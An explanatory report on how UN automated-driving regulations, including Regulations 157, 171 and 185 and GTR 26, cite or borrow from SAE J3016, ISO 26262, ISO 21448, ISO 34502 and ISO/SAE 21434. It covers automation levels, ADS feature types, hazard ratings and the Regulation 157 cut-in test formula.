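# UN automated driving rules and industry standards: SAE J3016, ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO 34502 and ISO/SAE 21434

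## How a UN vehicle regulation can use an industry standard

UN regulations and industry standards cover much of the same ground on automated vehicles, often in the same vocabulary. Governments write the regulations at the United Nations in Geneva, and these determine whether a manufacturer may put a vehicle on the market. Engineers write the standards in committees of SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and these describe how to design, analyse and test a vehicle. A manufacturer has to follow a standard only if a law or contract requires it, so the legal force of a standard depends on how a UN text uses it.

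### Who writes the rules and who writes the standards

The UN forum is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually known by its committee number, WP.29. It is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but any UN member may take part. It meets every March, June and November, and six working parties do the technical drafting. The one for automated vehicles is the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), which WP.29 set up in June 2018. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, GRVA's experts are typically regulators or technical specialists from transport ministries, vehicle approval authorities and industry organisations. A German official chairs GRVA, and China holds a vice-chair position.

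OICA, the international association of vehicle makers, also speaks in the sessions, and campaigners can propose amendments. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that archives WP.29's papers. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to July. Only countries that have joined the relevant treaty can vote, and the European Union casts the votes of its member states.

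SAE International is a US-based professional association. Its committee members are individual engineers, many of them employed by vehicle makers and suppliers, who vote as experts rather than as delegates of a government or a firm. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. They send experts to the working groups, and each body has one vote on the finished draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A transport ministry may have people in its national delegation, but it has no veto.

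International standards organisations were among those who worked on GRVA's newest drafts, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator and leads the US delegation to WP.29.

Five standards come up again and again in this work:

- SAE J3016 supplies the vocabulary of driving automation, including the levels from 0 to 5.
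- ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF: the risk from a system that has no fault but is inadequate for the situation, or that people foreseeably misuse.
- ISO 34502 gives a framework for evaluating automated driving systems against driving scenarios.
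- ISO/SAE 21434, a joint product of the two bodies, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles.

### Two agreements, two kinds of rule

WP.29 administers two relevant treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries adopt UN Regulations and apply them mostly through type approval. An authority checks a type of vehicle before sale and declares that it meets the regulation, and the maker then certifies that each vehicle it builds is identical to the approved one. The authority may designate a laboratory or inspection body, called a technical service, to do the testing. Under Article 3 of the current Agreement (United Nations, 2016), every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking".

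A party can decline to apply a new regulation, or stop applying an existing one with a year's notice. A party that applies a regulation may keep its own national rules in parallel if it accepts UN approvals as an alternative. Australia is a party but issues no type approvals.

The United States, Canada and China have not joined the 1958 Agreement. Under American law, makers certify that their own products comply, with no official check beforehand, though the authorities may later test samples from the market. The 1998 Agreement accommodates both this self-certification and official approval before sale. Its members establish Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) by consensus, whereas the 1958 Agreement needs only a qualified majority. This breadth comes with a weaker legal effect, since there is no mutual recognition and a GTR binds no maker until a country puts it into national law. According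 to NHTSA's notice, each party is expected to start its domestic process for adopting all or part of the GTR, and a party that concludes it cannot do so gives WP.29 written notice of the reason. Parties must also file progress reports, and session records on GlobalAutoRegs show that the secretariat has reminded some parties that they had not done so.

Sidley's lawyers thought in March 2026 that the United States "almost certainly" would not transpose the new GTR on automated driving. Federal law requires US vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas the GTR relies on a reasoned case for safety. China's representative, by contrast, told GRVA in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

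### The UN texts and the vote of June 2026

UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risk. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane while a driver stays available to take over. Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance, in which the system helps steer and control speed but the driver remains responsible. Regulation No. 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, cover automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, including in vehicles with no driver.

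Governments voted separately on Regulation 185 and the GTR on 24 June 2026. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the vote on Regulation 185 and backed it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the GTR. Both texts require a safety management system, meaning audited processes for managing safety over the life of the ADS, and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the texts rely more on these, and on monitoring and reporting in service, than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The status of industry standards therefore matters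 in practice, because a maker that has to argue that its system is safe will use arguments engineers already accept, and many of those are in ISO documents.

The June vote established GTR 26 but did not make Regulation 185 law, and the regulation was still a draft in the depositary notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026. The parties have six months from that notice to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do (at least 13 of the 62). If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except for any party that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply it. A WP.29 status report of 17 November 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, schedules entry into force for 28 January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which cannot be right for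 Regulation 185.

### Four ways to use a standard

Suppose a UN rule must address electronic faults, and its drafters know ISO 26262. They have four options, illustrated here with invented wording.

| Use of the standard | What the drafters might write |
|---|---|
| Required | "The maker shall comply with ISO 26262." |
| Named as an acceptable route or example | "The maker shall control the risk from malfunctions. Compliance with ISO 26262 is one way to show this." |
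| Borrowed without a name | "The maker shall show the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions." |
| Named only in guidance | The regulation mentions no standard. A separate, non-binding document lists ISO 26262 as a useful reference. |

UN texts can use the same standard in different ways, even within a single text, so each citation needs to be checked individually.

A regulation can require compliance with a standard, which makes the standard's clauses conditions of approval. The authority may demand evidence on each clause and must refuse approval if the maker falls short. A vehicle made equally safe by another method still fails, unless the regulation allows an alternative. This kind of drafting fits poorly with Article 1 of the 1958 Agreement, which calls for technical requirements that are "performance oriented wherever appropriate and not design-restrictive" and lets a regulation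 include alternatives.

The Agreement does make some standards mandatory for technical services, the organisations that do the checking, and lists them in its Schedule 2. In March 2026 the parties voted 35 to 0 to add ISO/IEC 17021, the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025) records. The German chair of GRVA explained that UN Regulations increasingly contain provisions on auditing a maker's processes, and technical services have to keep up. An auditor who examines a maker's safety management may therefore be bound by an ISO standard that does not bind the maker.

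**Named as an acceptable route or example.** The regulation sets a goal and names the standard as one way to meet it. The authority may demand proof that the goal is met, but it may not refuse a manufacturer merely for using another method. In practice, a manufacturer that uses its own method often has to compare it with the standard clause by clause and explain the gaps, which takes engineers' time. How much a manufacturer gains by following the standard depends on the regulation's wording. If compliance "shall be deemed" to satisfy the requirement, the authority has to accept it as sufficient. If compliance "may" be used as evidence, or the standard is introduced with "for example", the authority can still ask whether the manufacturer applied it properly and whether it covers the whole requirement.

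Drafters can take a definition, a phrase or a whole method from a standard without naming it. The authority can then require only what the regulation's own text requires, not the particular analyses and reports that the standard prescribes. Every maker has to satisfy the same text, whether or not it has used the standard. Following the standard earns no automatic credit, since a certificate of conformity with ISO 26262 is at most evidence, and the drafters may have changed the borrowed wording in a way that matters. Borrowing is also the hardest use to detect, because it requires comparing the two texts, and a shared phrase does not always prove that one text took it from the other.

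**A standard may be named only in guidance.** WP.29 often publishes a document alongside a regulation to explain how to meet it, sometimes called an "interpretation document". The one for the new ADS rules is still in draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it is meant to supply explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations". An authority therefore cannot refuse approval because a manufacturer did not follow a standard named only in that document. The manufacturer must still show compliance with the regulation, but can choose how.

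Guidance still influences how the rules are applied. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) aims to provide guidance on evidence and harmonise how makers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. An assessor who has read it will probably expect the standards it lists, and a maker who uses something else should expect more questions. That may be why people take care over the lists. One working paper from the drafting group, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, proposed adding ISO 21448 and two Chinese national standards to the examples for one part of the safety management audit. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect, so authorities could have only a draft to use with the first applicants.

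In all four cases, the authority that grants the approval makes the judgement. During the drafting of Regulation 185, Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities also extended to authorities in countries that merely receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that they did not. If one authority accepts a maker's own method in place of ISO 26262, the others cannot ask for an ISO certificate before letting the vehicle in. They can request the information behind the decision. If they find that vehicles on the road do not meet the regulation's technical requirements, they can bar their sale until the maker fixes the problem, and the authority that gave the approval must withdraw it if that has not happened within three months, or six at most. This check applies only once vehicles are on the road and only to the regulation's requirements,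 so an objecting country cannot use it to enforce a standard that appears only in guidance.

Under self-certification, nobody makes this judgement before a vehicle is sold. When a country writes GTR 26 into its own law, it decides what legal weight to give a standard the GTR cites. Until then, the citation does not oblige manufacturers in that country to do anything.

### Dated and undated references

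A reference to a standard can be dated or undated, which WP.29's papers call "static" and "dynamic". "ISO 26262:2018" is dated, so it refers to the 2018 edition until the parties amend the regulation, even if ISO publishes a new one. Manufacturers may then have to follow an edition that their own engineers no longer use. "ISO 26262" with no year is normally read as the latest edition. This keeps the regulation up to date with the technology, but it also lets the standards committee change what the regulation requires without a vote in WP.29 or the six-month period for objections. This matters more when the standard is required, because a new edition then changes the conditions of approval, than when a guidance document cites it, where little changes beyond the recommended reading.

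Dated references to standards need checking and updating, even in a short text. France and Ireland first proposed the addition to Schedule 2 in January 2025, in a paper that cited ISO/IEC 17021:2017 (GlobalAutoRegs, *1958 Agreement*, 2025). The version that went to the vote cited the 2015 edition. At the same session, WP.29 had to correct the year of another standard, ISO 17020, from 2025 to 2026.

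In November 2011 the chair of WP.29's working party on brakes and running gear, which GRVA later replaced, pointed out that UN Regulations contained both kinds of reference and asked for a clear policy. OICA preferred to decide case by case because a universal solution was hard to define. The chair also raised the problem that some of the standards were not freely available, and the US representative replied that standards cited in US legislation have to be. *Requests for guidance on the use of private standards in UN Regulations* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2011) records the exchange. Another UNECE group updated its recommendations on citing such standards in 2013, and a decade later a WP.29 agenda still listed "Reproduction and reference to private standards" as an item for guidance.

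## The SAE levels of automation and the UN's own categories

SAE J3016 defines terms and levels of driving automation but sets no requirements for vehicles. A regulator can require manufacturers to follow ISO 26262, but requiring compliance with J3016 would make little sense. A regulation can only borrow J3016's wording or use its levels to specify which systems a rule covers.

SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014. SAE and ISO developed the April 2021 edition in a joint working group, and ISO's version is called ISO/SAE PAS 22736. The two versions differ only in number, name and minor editing, according to ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The SAE version is free to download, so J3016 avoids the restricted access that troubled WP.29's brakes working party in 2011.

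### What decides a level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) starts with the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving in traffic. This task consists of steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time.

The level depends on whether a person or the system performs this task, which of them provides the fallback, and whether the system works only in a limited operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather. The fallback is needed when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave that domain. It consists of either continuing to drive or stopping the vehicle in what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition.

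| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who provides the fallback | Limited domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Yes |
| 2: partial | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Yes |
| 3: conditional | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Yes |
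| 4: high | System | System | Yes |
| 5: full | System | System | No |

Only systems at levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). Automatic emergency braking is level 0 because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same car may have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams.

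A level describes the role the manufacturer assigns to the person, regardless of what that person or the system actually does. Someone who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving is still the user who must be ready to take over. A level 5 feature stays at level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle, and a level 4 prototype stays at level 4 while a test driver supervises it. According to SAE, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer intended.

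A higher level does not mean a safer or more capable system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades because nothing can get in their way. A level 3 feature that has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable technology. J3016 therefore treats a description as accurate only if it gives both the level and the operational design domain.

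### From shared definitions to Regulation 171

The UN began with its own definitions of automation levels. In September 2016 the secretary of WP.29's group on automated driving presented a draft to the brakes working party. He called it a "living document" that would supply the concepts while the working party dealt with technical requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft definitions of Automated Driving under WP.29*, 2016). A later draft still had unsettled wording in square brackets, and WP.29 postponed it until March 2018.

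WP.29 then adopted the definitions in a weakened form. Under the final wording, the principles "may be treated as guidelines" for new regulations. A new endnote left the position of functional categories in the classification table open to further consideration, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the Definitions of Automated Driving under WP.29* (2018). The secretariat's consolidated version is reference document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/1140.

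Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, cites that document for the meaning of "automated driving system". Engineers usually place automated lane keeping at level 3, but the regulation defines it by what the system does.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems, refers to J3016 by name. Its introduction classes these systems as SAE level 2, or temporarily as level 1 when they provide only steering or only speed control. It also uses levels 3 to 5 to explain what an ADS is and why only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving.

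The regulation's scope and definitions contain no level number. Its definition of an ADS is almost word for word the one in J3016, including the phrase "collectively capable of performing the entire" driving task, but it leaves out J3016's statement that the term refers to levels 3, 4 and 5. The definition doesn't credit J3016, although the regulation names the standard a few pages earlier.

The statement about level 2 is in the introduction, so it helps to interpret the regulation but is not a condition of approval. Under paragraph 4.1, an authority must approve a vehicle type that meets paragraphs 5 to 10, so it could not refuse a system merely because it disagreed with the manufacturer about the SAE level.

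### Feature types 1 and 2

Regulation 185 and GTR 26 share much of their basic vocabulary with J3016. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and technology companies in the United States, told NHTSA that the draft GTR's definitions of ADS, dynamic driving task and operational design domain were in line with J3016 and its ISO counterpart. It called this alignment important for regulatory consistency. However, the two UN texts use their own categories to classify systems.

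These categories apply to features. An ADS feature is "an application of an ADS designed specifically for use within an ODD" (operational design domain), so one ADS may have a motorway feature and a parking feature. The wording comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which changed several EU definitions in March 2026 to align them with the UN's work. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives the same definition, which contains no level number, for the UN rules.

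The UN texts then separate features by their fallback. A type 1 feature can rely on a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must be ready to take over when the system asks. A type 2 feature does not need such a person for any fallback response, though there may be people on board. SAE made this point about type 2 in April 2026, in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). If a police officer is directing traffic, for example, a type 1 feature could respond by transferring control to the fallback user, under a proposal for the guidance document. A type 2 feature may have nobody available to take over.

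In May 2025, France circulated a paper on using the two types in other UN regulations that do not deal with automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A WP.29 task force has since proposed adding both definitions to Regulation 34, on fire risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would also exempt vehicles without manual controls from provisions that make sense only for vehicles with them.

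Type 1 corresponds roughly to level 3, and type 2 to levels 4 and 5. Since 2021, however, J3016 has allowed a level 3 vehicle to have nobody in it if a remote user is ready to take over by wireless link. Such a vehicle does not fit type 1 because it has no fallback user on board, but it also fits type 2 poorly because it still depends on a human for its fallback.

Type 1 also requires more of the system than level 3 does. J3016 does not require a level 3 feature to perform the fallback by itself, although some can do so in limited conditions. According to SAE's April paper, features of both UN types must aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving their operational design domain. A feature could therefore meet the definition of level 3 but not the UN requirements for type 1. Another paper from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended deleting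 an explanation of how the two types handle fallback, because the drafting group had not fully explored the differences.

The UN's wording defines every ADS feature as designed for use within an operational design domain, but a level 5 feature has no such limit. A manufacturer could satisfy the wording by declaring a domain that covers all roads and conditions a human driver could manage. The feature would then be type 2 in the UN scheme, the same as a shuttle confined to one business park.

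The schemes may also come to treat the person in the driver's seat differently. Under J3016, the user of a level 4 feature is a passenger, even if the system suggests that they resume driving. The system may also delay switching off when they ask it to. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter rule for type 2, under which the system could start handing over only if it judged the user available to drive, using the provisions written for fallback users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they argued that the present text could be misread as requiring the system to start handing over whenever the user asks.

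### Three systems under both schemes

With a motorway lane-keeping system of the kind Regulation 157 covers, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when asked, for instance before the exit. Such a system is an SAE level 3 feature and would be type 1 in Regulation 185's terms.

Level 3 and level 4 features can both hand back control, so this ability does not determine the level. For example, a level 4 motorway feature may alert the person before the exit. If that person is asleep, a level 4 feature has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, while a level 3 feature may sometimes manage it but does not guarantee it. In an interview SAE International published in 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for J3016, gave the example of a system that can pull over to the shoulder but fails on a bridge that has none. She also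 said that even a level 3 system has to deal with urgent situations itself, because nobody can take over safely in an instant.

A driverless robotaxi that works in one part of a city is normally level 4 and type 2, but its level can depend on how a remote worker helps it. Wendling described a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a remote worker sends instructions and the robotaxi carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the robotaxi is level 4. If the worker steers it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling put the robotaxi at level 3, although a passenger might not notice the difference.

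The UN group has not yet decided how to treat this kind of remote support. In October 2026 the United Kingdom sorted the existing terms into remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It suggested that the group agree on these categories and their definitions before considering new requirements, such as what an ADS must do when expected remote support does not arrive.

The third system drives from door to door while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in selected Californian cities from December 2026. Such a system is level 2 as long as the driver has to supervise it, however well it handles junctions and city traffic. It also falls outside both UN types, which apply only to features of an ADS. In a country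 that applies Regulation 171, it would need approval as a driver control assistance system.

A more capable system can have a lower level. A supervised door-to-door system may handle a far wider range of roads than the lane-keeping system, but its level is lower because its manufacturer does not promise that it will notice everything. Wendling gave the same explanation for the level of General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise, which does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong and so uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

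This makes the manufacturer's choice of role important in law as well as in marketing. The UN defines an ADS by whether the system can perform the whole driving task, but the manufacturer decides how much to promise. A company that keeps the driver responsible stays under Regulation 171 and does not have to meet Regulation 185.

Supervision is not necessarily the safer arrangement. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less, and that some may confuse it with full automation. The system should therefore monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, give warnings, and finally stop the car if the driver does not respond. Regulation 171 also notes that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention.

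### Criticism and revision

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examined how the public, vehicle manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels. The public come across the levels in the media and consider them when buying a car, though many will never read J3016. Manufacturers and policymakers use the levels in internal and external communication. The study found that specialised terms make communication more efficient. It also found that the taxonomy is less clear to people than it is supposed to be, and that the topics it addresses do not fully match those its audiences need.

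The numbering probably contributes to the misunderstanding. J3016 describes its levels as names rather than ranks, but anyone who sees a scale from 0 to 5 is likely to assume that 4 is better than 2. The scale also merges the division of roles with the limits on where a system works, a simplification that SAE acknowledges. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus", which is not a J3016 level. Wendling responded that "There are no in-betweens!", because a person either has to watch the road or does not.

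She generally defended J3016 as a coherent convention, though not the only one possible, and said it had made the debate about automation possible. She also said that it is an engineering standard not really aimed at the public. That is only a partial answer, because J3016's guiding principles include being useful in law, media and public discourse. SAE has made a simplified chart for the wider audience, but Wendling admitted that the committee had found no correct way to draw the detection of objects and events, which separates level 2 from level 3.

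Kim and colleagues want SAE's levels revised and updated, but conclude that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward". One improvement for buyers would be to state first whether they must watch the road. A regulator has a different problem, because it cannot verify a level by testing and needs rules on handing over control and stopping, whatever the level. The UN's two types give the regulator categories to which it can attach such rules, although the remote-driving cases show that some boundaries remain difficult.

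A 2026 edition of J3016 is on the agenda for the UN drafting group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists it only by title, "SAE J3016-2026". Even if the new edition redefined level 2, Regulation 171 would cover the same systems, because its scope does not depend on SAE level numbers. The agenda also includes transitions from an ADS to driver control assistance, in which the car would still steer and control its speed but the person in the driver's seat would have to start watching the road again.

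## Faults, functional limits and driving scenarios: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO 34502

The SAE levels and the UN feature types define who does the driving, but a manufacturer still has to show that its system drives safely. Suppose an automated car is travelling along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car, doing 20 m/s, cuts in from the next lane. The automated car may hit the other car because a radar has failed. Even if every component is working, they may collide because low sun has dazzled the camera, or because the cut-in is tighter than any the engineers tested, although the sensors detect the other car. ISO 26262 deals with the failed radar and ISO 21448 with the dazzled camera, while ISO 34502 helps engineers decide which cut-ins to test.

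### A failed sensor

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, starts with how a malfunction could affect the whole vehicle. Engineers list the hazards, such as "the car does not brake for a vehicle ahead", and rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure, from E1 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, not how often the part breaks. Controllability describes whether the driver or other people involved could avoid the harm. C1 means that at least 99% of them could, and C3 means that fewer than 90% could.

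The ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C3 gets level D, the strictest. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how rigorous the design and testing must be and how reliable the hardware must be. Engineers can split a level D requirement between two independent channels, such as a radar and a camera that can each trigger braking, and develop each channel to level B.

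Controllability is hard to apply when nobody is driving. With ordinary cruise control, the driver is watching the road and can brake if the radar fails. If 99% of drivers would brake in time, the hazard is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability, which gives level B. Without a driver, the same failure is rated C3 and the level rises to D. The standard also counts other road users, so in principle the driver who cut in might accelerate out of the way, but a manufacturer can hardly rely on that. A fallback user who is reading doesn't help much either, because the collision may be only a second or two away. Controllability will nearly always be C3 for such urgent hazards, leaving only severity and exposure to distinguish them.

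### A working sensor dazzled by glare

Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that make the system deviate from it. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) acknowledges that a functional limit could be called a kind of systematic fault, but explains that it needs different countermeasures. For example, a camera that cannot pick out a car against the sun may still meet its specification, in which case replacing it with another working camera of the same model would not solve the problem.

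ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in a component's performance or in the specification, for example if the specification omits what the car should do in low sun. The glare is a triggering condition because it activates the insufficiency, and the car fails to brake. Harm follows only if the scenario also contains something to hit, such as the vehicle cutting in. The analysis also covers foreseeable misuse. In one of ISO's examples, a driver supervising a level 2 system stops paying attention, a monitoring camera fails to detect this, and the system then steers the wrong way.

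ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. For example, a vehicle cutting in on a cloudy day may be a known, harmless scenario, while a cut-in against low sun is hazardous and remains unknown until somebody identifies it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the most troublesome group, but engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. For known hazards, they can add a sensor that glare does not affect, restrict the system to conditions it can handle, or hand control to a person. They look for unknown hazards with long road tests and simulation, and they keep looking after sale, since the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles in use.

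Engineers cannot prove that no unknown hazards remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO gives the example of using traffic statistics to derive a tolerable accident rate per kilometre. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system has fewer than one serious accident per 10 million km, a manufacturer would need about 30 million km without any. A significant software change could weaken that evidence.

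### Which cut-ins to test

A manufacturer cannot test every possible cut-in, but it can describe the possibilities systematically. ISO 34502, published in November 2022, sets out a process for doing this (ISO, 2022). Engineers set the safety objectives, define the relevant range of scenarios and identify risk factors within it. They then choose concrete tests, assign each one to simulation, a test track or the road, and evaluate the results.

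The annexes group critical scenarios by their source. The cut-in is a traffic disturbance, glare is a perception disturbance, and a slippery surface that lengthens braking is a vehicle-control disturbance. For the cut-in alone, engineers might vary the speed of the automated car, the closing speed, the gap and how quickly the other car moves sideways. Ten values of each would make 10,000 tests, even without varying sun or rain, so most have to run in simulation.

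ISO 34502 overlaps with ISO 21448, and ISO describes it as adding detail to that standard, but it starts from the road rather than from a particular system. It covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not a specific algorithm's weaknesses or random hardware faults. Different manufacturers can therefore reuse the same analysis, and ISO lists regulation as one possible use. ISO also reports a claim that complying with the standard may involve a patent, whose holder has agreed to license it on reasonable terms.

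ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity. A robotaxi company could use its method for city streets, but situations such as cyclists at junctions are outside the standard's scope.

### The cut-in rule in Regulation 157

None of these standards gives a single answer to how tight a cut-in the automated car must survive. Regulation 157 does, for automated lane keeping. Under United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

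v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. It counts from the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

The first term is the braking distance expressed as a time. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², removing a closing speed v takes a distance of v² / (2 × 6), and dividing that distance by v gives the time. The extra 0.35 s is equivalent to a short delay before braking starts. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, as in the motorway example, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 s.

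| Closing speed | Threshold time to collision | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The rule also applies only if the other car holds a constant speed lower than the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before the tyre reaches the reference point. The formula therefore does not apply if a driver cuts in and then brakes hard. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system might not avoid every such collision, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. The system must also meet the general requirement not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

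Authorities test more than one cut-in and choose the test parameters themselves, so a manufacturer cannot tune its system to a fixed list of tests. They must include some difficult cases and, if the scenario has any, some in which a collision is unavoidable.

### The careful driver behind the rule

Regulation 157 uses the simulated performance of a "competent and careful human driver" to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. Annex 3 offers two models of this driver. In the first, the driver notices a risk and brakes, while in the second, the driver anticipates the risk and brakes in proportion to it.

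| | Braking-only driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the response | Other car is over 0.375 m from its lane centre; the driver then takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk | Checks of sideways and lengthwise distance indicate a risk |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | 4 m/s² if comfortable braking is enough, up to 6 m/s² if not |

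At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the braking-only driver uses 11.5 m before touching the brake and about 9.5 m while braking, or 21 m in total. In the tightest cut-in that the formula covers, the gap is 11.8 m at the reference point and was 19 m when the sideways movement became visible 0.72 s earlier. This driver would therefore hit the other car. The automated system must avoid that collision, which is consistent with the annex's expectation that automated systems prevent some collisions that a human could not.

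The anticipating driver model brakes before a situation becomes an emergency. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for the need to brake early and one for how critical the situation is. With a closing speed of 10 m/s and no braking yet, the criticality score is 0 when the gap is at least 20 m and reaches 1 at about 15.8 m. As the gap shrinks between those distances, the planned deceleration rises from 4 to 6 m/s². The European Commission's research centre has published the software, so anyone can check how the model classifies a scenario.

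ISO 34502 handles the same question in informative annexes on traffic-related scenarios and on assessing driving behaviour. Informative annexes contain no requirements, so a manufacturer following ISO 34502 has to justify the reaction and braking values it uses. Regulation 157 gives values, but they are not equally binding. Its annex, titled "Guidance", says a manufacturer "should" use the figures for the braking-only driver and "shall" use those for the anticipating driver. The two documents also use "critical" differently. In the UN annex, a critical scenario is one in which the system may be unable to avoid a collision, while in ISO 34502 it is any scenario with at least one risk factor.

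The original UN Regulation 157 already contained the braking-only driver model when it took effect in January 2021, nearly two years before ISO published its standard. The regulation therefore did not take its model from the finished standard. ISO did not necessarily copy the UN either, because drafts of the ISO text were circulating before publication.

### What Regulation 157 takes from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

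Annex 4 of Regulation 157, on functional and operational safety, uses concepts from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without naming the standards in its definitions. It defines functional safety much as ISO 26262 does. Its term "operational safety" largely corresponds to the safety of the intended functionality in ISO 21448, and covers functional insufficiencies, fog, sunlight and foreseeable misuse.

The United Nations text and the standards define unreasonable risk differently. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society considers it unacceptable in the context. Annex 4 of the United Nations text requires the overall risk to be no higher than in a vehicle that a person drives competently and carefully. An engineer could satisfy ISO's process using a different benchmark and still fail the regulation.

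The requirements cover both kinds of sensor problem. The system must check itself for failures, and the authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit but may not test several failures at once. The manufacturer must have a strategy, such as slowing down, for glare and other conditions that shorten the detection range. Under a separate provision, a "single perception malfunction without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event, and a dazzled camera fits that description almost exactly. The manufacturer must satisfy the inspection body that its design achieves this.

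The annex names the ISO standards only in its last paragraph, which covers the assessors. They "shall in particular be competent as auditor/assessor for ISO 26262-2018" and for ISO/PAS 21448. "Shall" makes this binding on the assessors, but the manufacturer may use another method. The annex lists several hazard analysis techniques and also allows "any similar process". In practice, a manufacturer can expect an assessor trained in ISO 26262 to look for the kind of evidence that following ISO 26262 produces.

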